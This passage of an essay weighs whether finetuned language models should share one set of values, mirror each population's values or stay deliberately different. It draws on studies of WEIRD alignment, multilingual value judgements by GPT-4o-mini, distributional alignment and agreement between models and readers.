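Even if finetuning can make models agree, whether it should is a separate question. The strongest reason to want agreement applies to a limited set of values, such as human rights. A woman asking whether her husband may beat her should get the same answer from every model in every country, whatever the local survey average. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five models' answers to the WVS with the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, and checked them against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters from Asia, the Middle East and Africa. BLOOM and Qwen, which were less aligned with WEIRD values, gave more culturally varied responses but were 2% to 4% more likely to produce responses that violated human rights. Some models agreed, for example, that "a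 man who cannot father children is not a real man".

The main objection is that someone must decide what belongs in the shared set, and developers could easily include their own preferences. Human rights offer little guidance on how important God should be or whether people should be proud of their country. One response is to let the public choose, as *Collective Constitutional AI* did by keeping only statements that won enough agreement across groups of participants. Zhou and colleagues' result doesn't show that cultural variety itself causes violations. Their five models differed in age, training and values, and weaker safety training could produce both more varied answers and more offensive ones.

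A second view is that each population should get a model that reflects its own values. Otherwise a few companies' models could gradually spread one moral outlook through the advice they give. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence can be justified, using the languages of each country's survey. In the model's answers, WEIRD countries were closer to the rest of the world than in the surveys, while differences within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

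The effect varied by topic. GPT-4o-mini condemned tax evasion and bribery almost equally in every language, and its answers on abortion and homosexuality clustered around those of WEIRD countries. But on political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's do. Some of the compression comes from the method, because the prompts named no country and the researchers calculated one set of answers per language. Spain and a Spanish-speaking country in Latin America would therefore get the same answers. The study shows that language alone is a poor guide to a user's values, but it doesn't show that the model would erase these differences if it knew where the user lived.

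A model that accurately reflects a country's values can still serve some of its people badly. It would reproduce the country's prejudices, and a Jordanian who accepts divorce gains nothing from hearing the majority's disapproval repeated. Reproducing those views is the purpose when a model simulates a survey, but when it gives advice, a user's nationality is weak evidence of what they believe, and they may be asking precisely because they disagree with their neighbours.

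If one model could represent many outlooks, developers would not have to choose a population in advance. Researchers could ask it to predict Jordanian opinion, and a user could ask how a secular Jordanian or a devout Swede might see a problem. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues for such variety because, where people's values differ, a model with uniform output will inevitably favour one part of the population. This aim requires large distances between personas but sets no target for the distance between models, although two models that both represent Jordanians accurately will agree when answering as Jordanians.

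But the model still needs a default for the many users who never mention a country or an outlook. Offering a wide range of personas doesn't make that default neutral, and most people may never see the alternatives. The loss of variety after finetuning is also discouraging.

The remaining option is to keep models different on purpose. People could then choose a model that suits them or get a real second opinion, and one developer's mistakes would be less likely to reach everyone. At present, a second opinion may add less than it seems to. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that two models from rival laboratories had an average agreement score of 0.203, which was 75% of a model's agreement with its own second answer. In one series of models, agreement with human readers was only 0.029 to 0.042. Two readers agree with each other only about as much as a model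 agrees with a reader, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean the models are worse than people at judging what readers think.

Differences between models are useful only if they correspond to views that people hold. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B are far apart on the map, but nobody designed them to serve different communities. Four models in different places on the self-expression side of the map would give a user in Jordan four versions of an outlook that few Jordanians share. Variety is also of little use to someone who uses only the model that came with their phone.
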